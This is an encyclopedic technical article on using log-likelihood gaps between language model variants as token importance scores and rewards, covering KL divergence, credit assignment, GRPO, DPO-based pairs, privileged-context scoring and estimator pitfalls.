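# Log-likelihood gaps between model variants as token importance scores and rewards

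## What a log-likelihood gap is

A log-likelihood gap is the difference between the log-probabilities that two variants of a language model assign to the same token at the same position in a text. The variants may be two sets of weights, such as a model before and after further training. They may also be the same weights given two different prompts, or run with and without the correct answer in context. Researchers compute the gap for every token in a response (the full sequence being scored) and use the gaps to estimate which tokens matter, or to reward and penalise individual tokens during training.

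Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, use the gap as both an importance score and a reward. They prompt one model to be helpful and, separately, to leave out critical information, then convert the gap between the two behaviours into a reward for each token. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) describes a training method that scores a model's own output with and without a grading rubric in the context and adds the gap to the training signal. Researchers disagree about whether the gap is suitable for these uses. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, object that it measures how a model's prediction changes when its context gets richer, while training requires a measure of how the expected outcome changes when a token changes.

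### Token probabilities and logarithms

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position the model takes in the text so far and computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. To write text, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score an existing text, the software runs the model over it and records, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next.

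The probability of a whole response is the product of these conditional probabilities, a factorisation that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes as its starting point. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

Such products shrink very fast. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. At 2,000 tokens, the probability is so small that a computer's ordinary number format rounds it to zero. Real responses are much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods, reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Logarithms solve the problem by turning the product into a sum. The natural log of one half is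 −0.69, so the 1,000-token response has a log-probability, also called a log-likelihood, of −693, which is easy to store and compare. A log-probability is never positive, and values closer to zero mean more likely text.

### The gap and its sign

Call the first variant P and the second Q, and let s stand for the part of the response that precedes the token. For a candidate token v, the gap is

g(v | s) = log P(v | s) − log Q(v | s).

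Both variants score v after the same preceding response text, even if their prompts differ. The signed gap is positive when P gives v a higher probability than Q does, and negative when P gives it a lower one. The absolute gap is the size of the difference, without the sign. Swapping P and Q therefore changes only the signed gap, which reverses sign.

Take a single position with a vocabulary of only three tokens:

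| Token | Probability under P | Probability under Q | P divided by Q | Gap (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.69999 | 0.57 | −0.56 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 4.61 |

Token C has by far the largest gap, although both variants would rarely produce it. The gap measures proportional change, because a difference of logs is the log of a ratio. From Q to P, token A gains 30 percentage points and scores 0.69, while token C gains less than a tenth of a percentage point and scores 4.61. This reliance on proportional change causes much of the trouble with using gaps as importance scores.

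Gaps add up along a response. Since the log-probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under either variant, subtracting one sum from the other gives

g(y₁ | s₁) + g(y₂ | s₂) + … + g(y_T | s_T) = log [P(y) / Q(y)].

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood ratio of the whole response. If a response passed through two positions like the one in the table and took token A at one and token B at the other, its gaps would sum to 0.13, and P would be 1.14 times as likely as Q to produce it. The total is exact, but how it is divided among tokens depends on their order, because each gap is conditional on the earlier tokens. Suppose an early token commits the response to a method of proof that P is more likely to choose than Q, and both variants then carry out the method in the same way. The early token receives nearly all of the gap, and the hundreds of tokens of working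 receive almost none. If P and Q differ only in how they carry out the method, the gap falls on the working instead.

### KL divergence

A gap belongs to one token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, summarises the whole distribution at a position: it is the average gap when the tokens come from P,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v | s) × g(v | s), summed over all tokens v.

In the three-token example, the average gap over tokens from P, KL(P‖Q), equals 0.196. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Averaging over tokens from Q instead and reversing the sign of the gaps gives a different value, KL(Q‖P), which is 0.185 here. The average can be 0.196 even when a single gap is 4.61 because each gap is weighted by the token's probability under P.

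### Reward, value and credit

A reward is a number that measures how desirable an action or a result is. It adds information about whether a response is good, which nothing so far has included. In training on mathematics, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and it arrives only after the last token.

The action value of a token is the expected final reward if the model writes that token now and then continues as usual. The advantage is the action value minus the expected reward before the choice. Suppose a model finishes 50% of its attempts correctly from some point in a solution, but 80% if it writes "factorise" next. The action value of "factorise" is then 0.8 and its advantage is 0.3. Advantages at that point average to zero over the model's own choices, so if one token is better than average, some other token must be worse. "Advantage" is also used more loosely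 for the number by which a training algorithm scales the update for a token, whether or not that number estimates the difference in expected reward well.

Credit assignment is the task of deciding how much each token contributed to the success or failure of the whole response. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and finds that the field agrees on the informal idea of credit but has no settled mathematical definition. Researchers usually use action values as a proxy. In the survey's introductory example, a small maze of choices, the first move alone decides whether the agent reaches the reward. Every later move therefore has an advantage of zero, even if it looks purposeful.

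### Why one score per response is too coarse

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is now the standard baseline for token-level methods. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and a checker or reward model scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in the response as its advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token of a correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each token of an incorrect one gets −0.58. *DRACO* (2026) explains that a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. If all eight responses are correct, or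 all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this kind of outcome-only training gives identical credit to every position in a response. GRPO separates good responses from bad ones without identifying which tokens made them good. If a response succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, GRPO reinforces the preamble and filler as strongly as that step.

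Uniform credit does less damage over many samples, because the irrelevant pushes roughly cancel while the useful ones accumulate. For example, if the same filler word appears in all eight responses, the two correct ones push it up by about 3.5 in total and the six incorrect ones push it down by about the same. But Mishra and colleagues note that the final reward of a single response is an unbiased but high-variance estimate of a token's action value. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), uniform credit also wastes gradient on uninformative tokens and dilutes it at decisive ones. The problem is worse for long responses. Zhang calls the uniform rule a crude approximation that works for shorter responses, and cites software-engineering agents that average 64 turns and 131,000 tokens before receiving a single reward.

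Assigning credit more precisely takes more computation. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network to predict the expected reward at every token. *DeepSeekMath* argues that this network is typically about as large as the model itself, and that it is hard to make accurate at each token when only the last one carries a reward. One can instead estimate action values directly by restarting the model from each position and counting successes, but eight restarts at each of 23,000 positions would require 184,000 extra continuations for one response. Other proposals aim to get local information with less computation. For instance, *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradients of a frozen reward model.

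The gap is easier to compute than the advantage. It takes two scoring passes over existing text, with no new sampling and no extra network to train, and gives a number for every token. It would therefore be convenient if the gap equaled the advantage.

### History

Statisticians used likelihood ratios long before language models existed. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 showed that the ratio gives the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced their divergence in 1951 to distinguish statistical populations, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists "information for discrimination" among its names. In 2022, contrastive decoding brought log-likelihood gaps into text generation by choosing tokens to which a large model assigns much higher probability than a small one does. Direct Preference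 Optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its derivation treats the log-ratio between the trained model and its starting point as an implicit reward.

### Three claims about the gap

Shen and colleagues write that the absolute gap measures how strongly a token distinguishes the helpful variant from the unhelpful one, and that tokens with larger gaps therefore "play more significant roles in determining response quality." They rescale the gap, set small scores to zero, and use the result as the token's reward, positive if people preferred the response and negative if they did not. Each of these steps rests on a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

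The difference claim, that the gap shows where two models differ, is close to true by definition. *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference* (Verdú, 2024) states the general result that the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio, under either of two probability measures, contains everything relevant to distinguishing them. In the three-token example, someone who thought P and Q equally likely to have written a text should, after seeing token C, put the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of P.

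According to the importance claim, the gap shows which tokens matter to an outcome. The definition of the gap doesn't support this, because it doesn't include the outcome. Let A, B and C be "So", "Thus" and "Ergo" at the start of a sentence, and suppose the model reaches the right answer equally often after each. All three advantages are then zero, but C still has a gap of 4.61. A token that does matter can also have a gap of zero. If both variants are equally likely to make an arithmetic slip, the wrong digit has no gap even though it makes the answer wrong. A proper test of the claim is to return to the same point in the response, write one token or another, let the model continue and compare the rewards. Zhang defines credit by a comparison of this kind, and treats ratios between models' probabilities as proxies until someone has calibrated them against it. He also warns against merging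 predictive value, information gain and causal contribution into a single quantity called credit.

The reward claim, that the gap is fit to train on, requires more than a correct ranking. The relative sizes of the scores also matter, because training moves probabilities in proportion to them. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of three tokens with action values of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 4. The order is right, but training on the scores would concentrate too heavily on the top token. The claim also depends on what else is in the training signal. They argue that a noisy score that would do harm as the only target may still help as a small addition to the outcome reward, whereas a systematically wrong score can do harm in either role. *Using Experience Twice* multiplies the signed gap by a coefficient and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. With a coefficient of 0.1, token C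 in a correct response from the group of eight would receive 1.73 + 0.46 = 2.19, and token B would receive 1.67.

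## Choosing the two variants

Any difference between the two variants can affect the gap, including differences the researcher didn't intend. In practice, variants meant to differ only in helpfulness also differ in length, style, format or the particular facts in their prompts, and subtracting one log-probability from the other can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of helpfulness.

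In the formulas below, M(v | c, s) is the probability that model M gives token v after the response text s, when the prompt contains the user's question and the context c.

### One model under opposed prompts

The cheapest pair is a single model with two prompts that ask for opposite behaviour:

g(v | s) = log M(v | c⁺, s) − log M(v | c⁻, s).

This takes two forward passes (runs of the model over the text) per response, and no training. Shen and colleagues use it to score answers from a dataset in which people had picked the better of two responses to the same request. Their "positive face" prompt describes a helpful, accurate and thorough assistant, and asks for relevant details, examples and next steps. Their "negative face" prompt tells the model that it is "LazyBot" and has 50 "efficiency tokens", which are points in an imaginary game:

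| LazyBot's behaviour | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Complex analysis | −6 |
| Detailed explanations | −5 |
| Adding context; research effort | −4 each |
| Giving examples; offering suggestions | −3 each |
| Minimal answers | +3 |
| Brief responses; avoiding elaboration | +2 each |
| Simple one-liners | +1 |

All of these rules concern how much the model writes or how hard it works, rather than whether its answers are correct. The prompt describes worse behaviour as the points run out, but LazyBot starts in the top band, where it is only reluctant and brief, and short answers keep it there. The gap may therefore reflect length and detail as much as helpfulness.

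Suppose that after a first paragraph the positive variant continues with probability 0.9 and the negative variant with probability 0.2, and that both would continue with the same words. The first token of the second paragraph then has a gap of log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50, whether the paragraph contains a useful example, padding or a false claim. But a wrong date in a one-line answer may have a gap close to zero, because the negative variant is prompted to be lazy, not to make errors.

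The two prompts also differ in format, since one is a plain list of guidelines and the other is a game with a persona, a running score and headings in capitals. A cleaner pair would use the same format, ask for answers of the same length, and differ only in whether they ask for content that meets the user's need.

### Two models trained in opposite directions

Instead of prompting one model in two ways, researchers can train two copies of it apart:

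g(v | s) = log M⁺(v | s) − log M⁻(v | s).

In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) use gaps to weight tokens in DPO training and compare three ways of building the pair. The simplest uses opposed prompts, such as one for a harmless assistant that refuses risky requests and one for a harmful assistant that answers everything. For the second, they fine-tune one copy of the model on the responses people preferred and another on the responses people rejected. For the third, they use DPO to train one copy on the preference data and another on the same data with the labels swapped. They estimate that the trained pairs bring total computation to about three times that of ordinary DPO.

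Liu and colleagues then trained LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on a safety dataset with each set of weights. They used an automatic classifier to judge whether the models' answers to harmful requests were safe, and GPT-4 to compare the answers with those of models trained with plain DPO. They also asked GPT-4 to pick out the words that made a response harmless, and checked how highly the weights ranked those words. Random weights would put them at about the 50th percentile.

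| Pair behind the weights | Safe answers, LLaMA2-7B | Safe answers, Mistral-7B | Win rate against DPO, Mistral-7B | Average percentile of GPT-4's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 74.4% | 81.2% | – | – |
| Opposed prompts | 75.9% | 80.1% | 48.9% | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuned on preferred / rejected | 89.6% | 93.6% | 66.7% | 77.8 |
| DPO / DPO with labels swapped | 96.7% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 88.3 |

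The trained pairs did much better than the opposed prompts, which barely changed the result. The extra computation doesn't explain the difference, since plain DPO run for three times as long reached only 79.8% on LLaMA2-7B. On two datasets, the LLaMA2-7B scores for opposed prompts, except the win rates, are identical to those of another baseline, TDPO, which suggests a copying error. The Mistral-7B scores don't have this problem and show the same pattern.

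Liu and colleagues also tried random weights, which cut safe answers to 21%. This control is harsh because they drew the weights from the range −0.5 to 1.5. If the draws were uniform, about a quarter of the weights would be negative and push their tokens the wrong way. Equal weights are a fairer control and gave 74.9% safe answers, about 22 points below the best pair.

Liu and colleagues attribute the prompts' poor results to a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and the text that the prompted model would write itself. To test this, they had the model write new training responses under the two opposed prompts. With these responses, the prompt pair reached 68.3% safe answers, compared with 49.8% for plain DPO and 81.3% for the DPO-trained pair. But the test favours the prompts, since the same two were used both to write the responses and to score them. The summed gap is then the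 log-likelihood ratio of the text under the two prompts that could have produced it, so it is bound to separate the two groups well. The result is weak evidence about responses from elsewhere, which are what Shen and colleagues score.

A trained pair picks up anything that correlates with preference in its training data. In one example from the dataset, a user wants to start a pyramid scheme. The preferred response is a short refusal, and the rejected one is a numbered list of steps. After enough examples like this, "Step 1" could get a strongly negative gap even in a recipe. Liu and colleagues also found that weights from the DPO-trained pair rise towards the end of long responses, both preferred and rejected. They suspect this happens because DPO trains on whole responses, which may give stronger signals later in the response, when the model has more text to use.

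### A model after and before training

Training usually leaves two variants behind anyway, the model as it is now and the model as it was at the start:

g(v | s) = log M_after(v | s) − log M_before(v | s).

Comparing a trained model with its starting model takes little extra compute, because many reinforcement learning setups already run the starting model to limit drift from it. In DPO's derivation, the signed gap is the implicit reward, but this depends on assumptions about how the model was trained. Without those assumptions, the gap reflects everything that training changed. If training raised accuracy and also made the model use more bullet points, both changes appear in the gap. Part of the gap may also come from memorisation if the scored text was in the training data.

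### One model with and without privileged context

Privileged context is information that the scoring variant sees and the model in training does not, such as a correct solution, a critique of an earlier attempt, or a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). The one-sided gap compares the model with this context and without it:

g(v | s) = log M(v | c, s) − log M(v | s).

*CoRT*, a training method for tasks graded by rubric, computes the gap by scoring the same response under the original prompt, which contains the rubric, and under a matched prompt without the criteria. This adds one forward pass and no new text. The gap serves as a proxy for how much each token depends on the rubric, and training with it beat GRPO by 4.4 percentage points on average. However, a token can depend on the rubric even when the response doesn't satisfy it. If a criterion asks for two sources, the words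 "two sources" may get a large gap even if no sources follow.

The matched prompt matters because a rubric usually comes with other instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares a model with and without a rubric. Besides the criteria, the system prompt in its rubric condition describes a careful, helpful assistant, asks for the best possible answer, and tells the model to stay truthful and not to mention the criteria. The other condition has no system prompt. Token gaps between these two contexts would mix the effect of the criteria with the effect of the other instructions.

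In *Using Experience Twice*, the model acts without a rubric, which is added only for scoring. The two scoring passes take little compute, but producing the rubric takes a lot. For each task, the model reads its own eight attempts and writes four candidate rubrics. A verifier then marks every attempt against every criterion, and the method keeps the rubric whose marks correlate best with the rewards. If each rubric had five criteria, this would take 160 judgements per task. The model also writes the rubric from the same attempts it later scores, so a token's probability could rise simply because the rubric repeats words from the attempt.

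In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured an extreme case of this copying, in which the context is the response itself. When a correct response was given as its own context, the share of tokens with a probability above 0.99999 rose by roughly 30%, whereas giving another correct solution to the same problem as the context left the distribution almost unchanged. They therefore never use a response as its own context.

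Seeing even a separate correct solution changes a model's style as well as its mathematics. The model writes more briefly and assertively, with fewer hedges. Pan and colleagues sorted tokens into "task" tokens, such as digits and operators, and "style" tokens, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and line breaks. The average absolute gap was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* finds that the largest shifts from outcome information often fall on interchangeable wording and don't reliably point in the right direction for training. Style tokens can still be important. The style list in *RLCSD* includes "but", "if" and "no", and a "Wait" can begin the correction that saves a solution.

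### A helpful against a misleading context

If seeing any solution makes the model more assertive, then showing it a wrong solution should have much the same effect on style. Pan and colleagues use this to cancel some of the unwanted difference. Their two-sided gap compares the model with a correct solution and the same model with an incorrect one:

g(v | s) = log M(v | c_right, s) − log M(v | c_wrong, s).

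Both solutions appear in the same template, which labels each as the reference solution with the "correct final answer". The wrong solutions come from the model's own failed attempts at the question. The difference between style and task tokens shrank substantially with this gap.

They also directly compared one-sided and two-sided gaps in three training methods, using Qwen3-4B. OPSD trains the model to match the predictions it makes when given the solution, while RLSD and RLCSD use the gap to adjust the GRPO advantage. The scores are average percentages on mathematics competitions and on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

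| Training method | Mathematics, one-sided | Mathematics, two-sided | Logic, one-sided | Logic, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | 76.2 | 77.2 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
| RLSD | 75.8 | 77.2 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| RLCSD | 74.8 | 78.4 | 61.5 | 68.2 |

The two-sided gap did better in every row, but the large gains are all in RLCSD, which Pan and colleagues designed around it. In the other two methods, the gains range from 0.1 to 1.4 points.

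A misleading context doesn't make every incorrect response more likely, because responses can be wrong in different ways. For example, a solution that misreads the question doesn't make a response that drops a minus sign more likely. Pan and colleagues tested this by pairing each incorrect response with the wrong solution least like it. The average gap had the wrong sign in 51% of incorrect responses, so using it as a reward would have reinforced about half of them. Averaging the probabilities over several wrong solutions reduced that share to under 8%. Among correct responses, 98.9% had a positive average gap even with a single random wrong solution.

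The main experiments average over four wrong solutions, which requires five scoring passes with a solution in view. Scoring took 14.2 seconds per training step, compared with about 9.5 for one-sided methods. This was a small part of the 892-second step, most of which was spent generating text and updating the model. Like GRPO, the method needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

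The two contexts use the same template but can differ in more than correctness. In the main experiments, the correct solution came from the dataset and the model itself wrote the wrong ones, so authorship, style and length can differ too. The solutions also contain different values. If the correct solution ends in 12 and the wrong one in 15, a response that ends in "12" is likely to get a large positive gap on that token, even if the answer was a guess.

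### Variants that are too close or too far apart

If the variants barely differ, the gaps are close to zero and small disturbances can dominate them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to train large models with fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that this is a particular risk with LoRA, because the adapter keeps the model so near its starting point that the gaps between the trained and original models shrink towards zero.

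Rescaling can then hide the problem. Many methods turn gaps into weights that add up to one within each response:

wₜ = (|gₜ| + ε) / Σₖ (|gₖ| + ε), where ε is a small constant.

Suppose 99 tokens in a 100-token response each have a gap of 0.0001 and the other has a gap of 0.01. The token with the larger gap became only 1% more likely, but it receives half of all the credit if ε is negligible. If ε is much larger than the gaps, every token receives about 1% of the credit, so the gaps have almost no effect.

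Lafuente-Mercado used weights of this kind to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model with an adapter for 100 steps on mathematics problems. He measured their concentration by the effective number of tokens, 1/Σwₜ², which equals the response length when all weights are equal. This number averaged 5.5% of the response length, which in a 500-token response is as concentrated as giving equal credit to about 28 tokens and none to the rest. The trained model solved 56.5% of 200 test problems, compared with 62.0% for a model trained with uniform credit.

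These results fit the argument but don't establish it. Weights based on surprisal, the negative log-probability under the trained model alone, were just as concentrated, at 5.2%. Surprisal doesn't compare two variants, so the closeness of the variants can't explain that concentration. The model may be almost certain of most tokens, which would leave most scores near zero on either measure. Every run used an adapter, so there is no comparison with full training. The difference in accuracy is 11 problems in a single run. Concentrated weights could even be right if only a few tokens matter. It therefore helps to look at the raw gaps before rescaling them.

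If the variants are too far apart, one may give almost no probability to a token that is plausible under the other. The gap for that token is then enormous, though still finite because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. Liu and colleagues limit gaps to between −0.5 and 1.5 before converting them into weights, so that no token in a preferred response counts more than about 4.5 times as much as normal. When they widened the limits to −4 and 8, which allows weights of nearly 3,000, the share of safe answers fell from 96.7% to 91.8% and the win rate against DPO fell from 79.3% to 69.4%.

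The distance between the two variants can also change what the gap measures. On a dataset of general conversation and reasoning, DPO with swapped labels produced a model that scored 2.5 out of 10 on a chat benchmark, compared with 6.6 for normal DPO. Liu and colleagues give this clear contrast as one reason their weights worked well on that dataset, where they achieved a 69.2% win rate against DPO. But a model that scores this low may have lost basic competence, and the gap would then reflect fluency as well as preference.

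Pan and colleagues found a similar effect between separately trained models. They trained a small base model, one with no instruction training, to imitate each of two larger "teachers". One teacher had extensive instruction training, and its largest average gaps from the student were on the marker that ends a text (29.2, a ratio of about five trillion), "The" and paragraph breaks. The other was a base model further trained only on mathematics, and its largest gaps were smaller and were on tokens such as "3" (11.6) and "subsets". The instruction-trained teacher scored higher on mathematics on average (34.9% against 32.5%), but its student scored lower (15.7% against 20.7%). With only two teachers, the cause could be something other than style.

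### The pairs side by side

The costs below are for scoring a response that already exists.

| Pair | What the gap isolates | Main confound | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, opposed prompts | Tokens that one instruction favours over its opposite | Length, detail and format that the prompts ask for | Two forward passes |
| Two models trained in opposite directions | Features of preferred as against rejected responses | Anything else that goes with preference in the data | Two training runs and two passes |
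| A model after and before training | Everything that training changed | Changes in style; memorised text | Two passes, often already part of training |
| One model with and without privileged context | Tokens that the extra information makes more or less likely | A shorter, more assertive style; copying from the context | Two passes, one of them often already done, plus the cost of the solution, critique or rubric |
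| One model, helpful against misleading context | Agreement with the helpful context over the misleading one | Which mistakes the misleading context contains; differences in authorship and length | Two passes, or five with four misleading contexts |

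## Scoring text and what KL divergence justifies

### Computing the gaps

To score a response, the software runs the first variant once over its prompt followed by the response and records the log-probability of each response token. It then does the same with the second variant and its prompt, and takes the difference between the two log-probabilities at each token. Scoring a response is much faster than generating it because the text already exists, so the model can process every position at once.

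A model's prediction for a token appears at the position just before that token. A script that ignores this offset compares every token with the wrong prediction, and the numbers may still look plausible. The marker that ends the response is also worth scoring because variants often differ in when they stop, but datasets often store responses without that marker.

Two prompts for the same model share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, but two unrelated models may not. If one tokeniser keeps "factorise" whole and the other splits it into "factor" and "ise", their log-probabilities can't be subtracted token by token. One can add up the log-probabilities of the two pieces and compare the variants on the whole word, or compare only whole texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares 1,018 models on 10,000 whole passages and divides the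 results by length in bytes, because different tokenisers give different token counts.

Temperature is the number that divides the model's raw scores before softmax. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly and widen the gaps. In the three-token example, a temperature of 0.5 changes the gaps of A, B and C from 0.69, −0.56 and 4.61 to 1.50, −1.01 and 9.32. Both variants therefore need the same temperature, normally 1.

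Many programs also drop unlikely tokens when generating text. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, and gives the rest a probability of zero. With a total of 0.95, both variants in the example would drop token C. Its log-probability would then be minus infinity under both, so the gap would be undefined. Scoring should therefore use the full vocabulary, even if sampling didn't.

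Even with the full vocabulary, rounding can turn small probabilities into zeros. The smallest positive number in the 16-bit format float16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so software should compute log-probabilities directly from the raw scores instead of taking logs of rounded probabilities. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, can represent tiny numbers but has only about two to three significant digits. It rounds a log-probability near −12 to the nearest sixteenth, which can erase a gap of 0.01 between two variants.

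Some commercial models don't provide log-probabilities. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, list Anthropic's Claude API as an example, and estimate such models' probabilities by sampling the next token many times. In most of the settings they tested, 1,000 samples detected a model's text almost as well as exact probabilities did. Sampling is less suitable for measuring the gap on an individual token. Token C has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under Q, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss it and its estimated probability would be zero.

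### The average gap depends on who wrote the text

KL(P‖Q) is the average gap only if P wrote the tokens. For tokens from any source D, the average is

average gap under D = KL(D‖Q) − KL(D‖P).

This follows from adding and subtracting log D inside the gap, which gives log P − log Q = (log D − log Q) − (log D − log P). Averaged over tokens from D, the first bracket is KL(D‖Q) and the second is KL(D‖P). If D is P, the second divergence is zero and the average gap is KL(P‖Q). If D is Q, the first is zero and the average gap is −KL(Q‖P).

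| Source of the tokens | How often it writes A, B and C | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60%, 39.9%, 0.1% | 0.196 |
| Q | 30%, 69.999%, 0.001% | −0.185 |
| Another source, D₁ | 45%, 55%, 0% | 0.003 |
| Another source, D₂ | 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.331 |

On text from D₁ the average is almost zero because D₁ is about equally far from P and Q, even though P and Q are as far apart as before. On text from D₂ the average is higher than on P's own text, because D₂ often produces token C, which both variants predict badly but Q predicts much worse. The average on outside text therefore shows which variant predicts that text better, not how much the variants differ.

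*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses this identity to calculate how much text it takes to tell a better model from a worse one. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalent result for a training method that rewards a model for reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text. The reward is the gap in the token's log-probability between the prediction with the reasoning and a prediction without it. Averaged over the data, this gap equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the text. Cross-entropy is the sum of the text's entropy, or unpredictability, and the model's divergence from the source (*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, 2025). The entropy is the same for both predictions, so it cancels in the average gap.

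The identity matters for preference datasets because neither variant wrote the responses. Shen and colleagues score the training split of HH-RLHF, which has about 112,000 examples. A positive average signed gap on these responses means that the model predicts them better with the helpful prompt than with the LazyBot prompt, but length alone could cause this.

The spread of the gaps can provide information that their average doesn't. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* proves that, if both models are close to the source of the text, the variance of the summed gap across texts is about twice the KL divergence between them. By this estimate, a version of Llama-3-8B further trained on preference data is 7 nats (natural-log units) from the original on passages of about 972 bytes, while Hermes-2-Theta, another model built on Llama-3-8B, is 222 nats away. These calculations clip the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods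 so that a few extreme values don't dominate. The assumption that both models are close to the source is hard to defend when one of them is prompted to be LazyBot.

### From single tokens to whole responses

The divergences at a response's positions add up, much as its gaps do:

KL(P‖Q) over whole responses equals the sum of the KL at each position, averaged over responses from P.

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The responses in the average must come from P, because the earlier tokens determine which later positions the model reaches. Suppose P begins a proof with algebra 90% of the time and geometry 10% of the time, while Q chooses each half the time. After "algebra" the variants behave identically, but after "geometry" their divergences at later positions total 2. The first choice contributes 0.37 and the later positions contribute 0.1 × 2, for a total of 0.57. Averaging instead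 over a dataset in which half the proofs use geometry raises the later positions' contribution to 1 and the total to 1.37, even though the variants are the same.

### Estimating KL from sampled gaps

Software can compute KL exactly at a single position by summing over the vocabulary. There are too many possible responses to do the same for whole responses, so researchers estimate KL from samples. The simplest method samples responses from P and averages their summed gaps. This estimate is correct on average, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it varies a lot and can even be negative, although KL can't be. The paper proposes replacing each sampled gap with the exact KL at that position.

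Storing the whole distribution at every position takes a lot of memory. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this with options that use less, including drawing a few extra tokens at each position and recording only their log-probabilities. It also warns against replacing negative estimates with zero, which biases the result. In the three-token example, setting token B's gap to zero would raise the average over P's tokens from 0.196 to 0.42.

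Researchers often use estimators from a blog post by John Schulman, an AI researcher who led the work on PPO. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas, which he calls k1, k2 and k3. For a token sampled from P with gap g, they are:

| Estimator | Formula | Bias when true KL is 0.005 / 0.5 | Standard deviation, as a multiple of true KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | g | none / none | 20 / 2 |
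| k2 | g²/2 | 0.2% / 25% | 1.42 / 1.73 |
| k3 | e^(−g) − 1 + g | none / none | 1.42 / 1.7 |

Schulman tested these estimators on pairs of bell curves instead of language models. k3 adds e^(−g) − 1 to g. Because e^(−g) is Q divided by P, its average is 1 when tokens are sampled from P. The added term therefore averages zero, so it leaves the average of g unchanged while offsetting much of the variation in g.

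A good estimator of KL isn't necessarily a good score for a token. In the running example, k3 gives 0.193 for token A and 0.192 for token B, although P favours A and Q favours B. These near-identical values make k3 stable, but they hide which variant favours the token. k3 also estimates KL only when the tokens are sampled from the distribution it assumes. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, the result is never negative but estimates neither KL divergence. On text from D₂, the average k3 would be 0.53, compared with a true KL(P‖Q) of 0.196.

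### Errors in the gradients

Training methods that penalise KL divergence from a reference model need to estimate both the divergence and its gradient, which is how the divergence changes with the model's parameters. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating a correct estimate of the divergence usually gives the wrong gradient. Changing the parameters changes both the log-likelihood gap between the two models on each token and which tokens the model in training samples, but ordinary automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate misses the second effect.

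Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(Q‖P), with the two models swapped. This still pulls P towards Q, but when there is also a reward, training settles on a different model from the intended one. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient at a single position, even though it is a biased estimate.

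Summing the correct gradients for single positions doesn't give the gradient for the whole response, because each token also affects the positions that follow. In the proof example, penalizing only the first choice would push P's probability of geometry from 10% to 50%, to match Q. If the penalty also counted the later divergence of 2, and that divergence stayed fixed, the best probability would be about 12%. To include this effect, Tang and Munos scale each token's update by the sum of the gaps from that token to the end of the response. The KL penalty then works like a negative reward that the model receives at each token.

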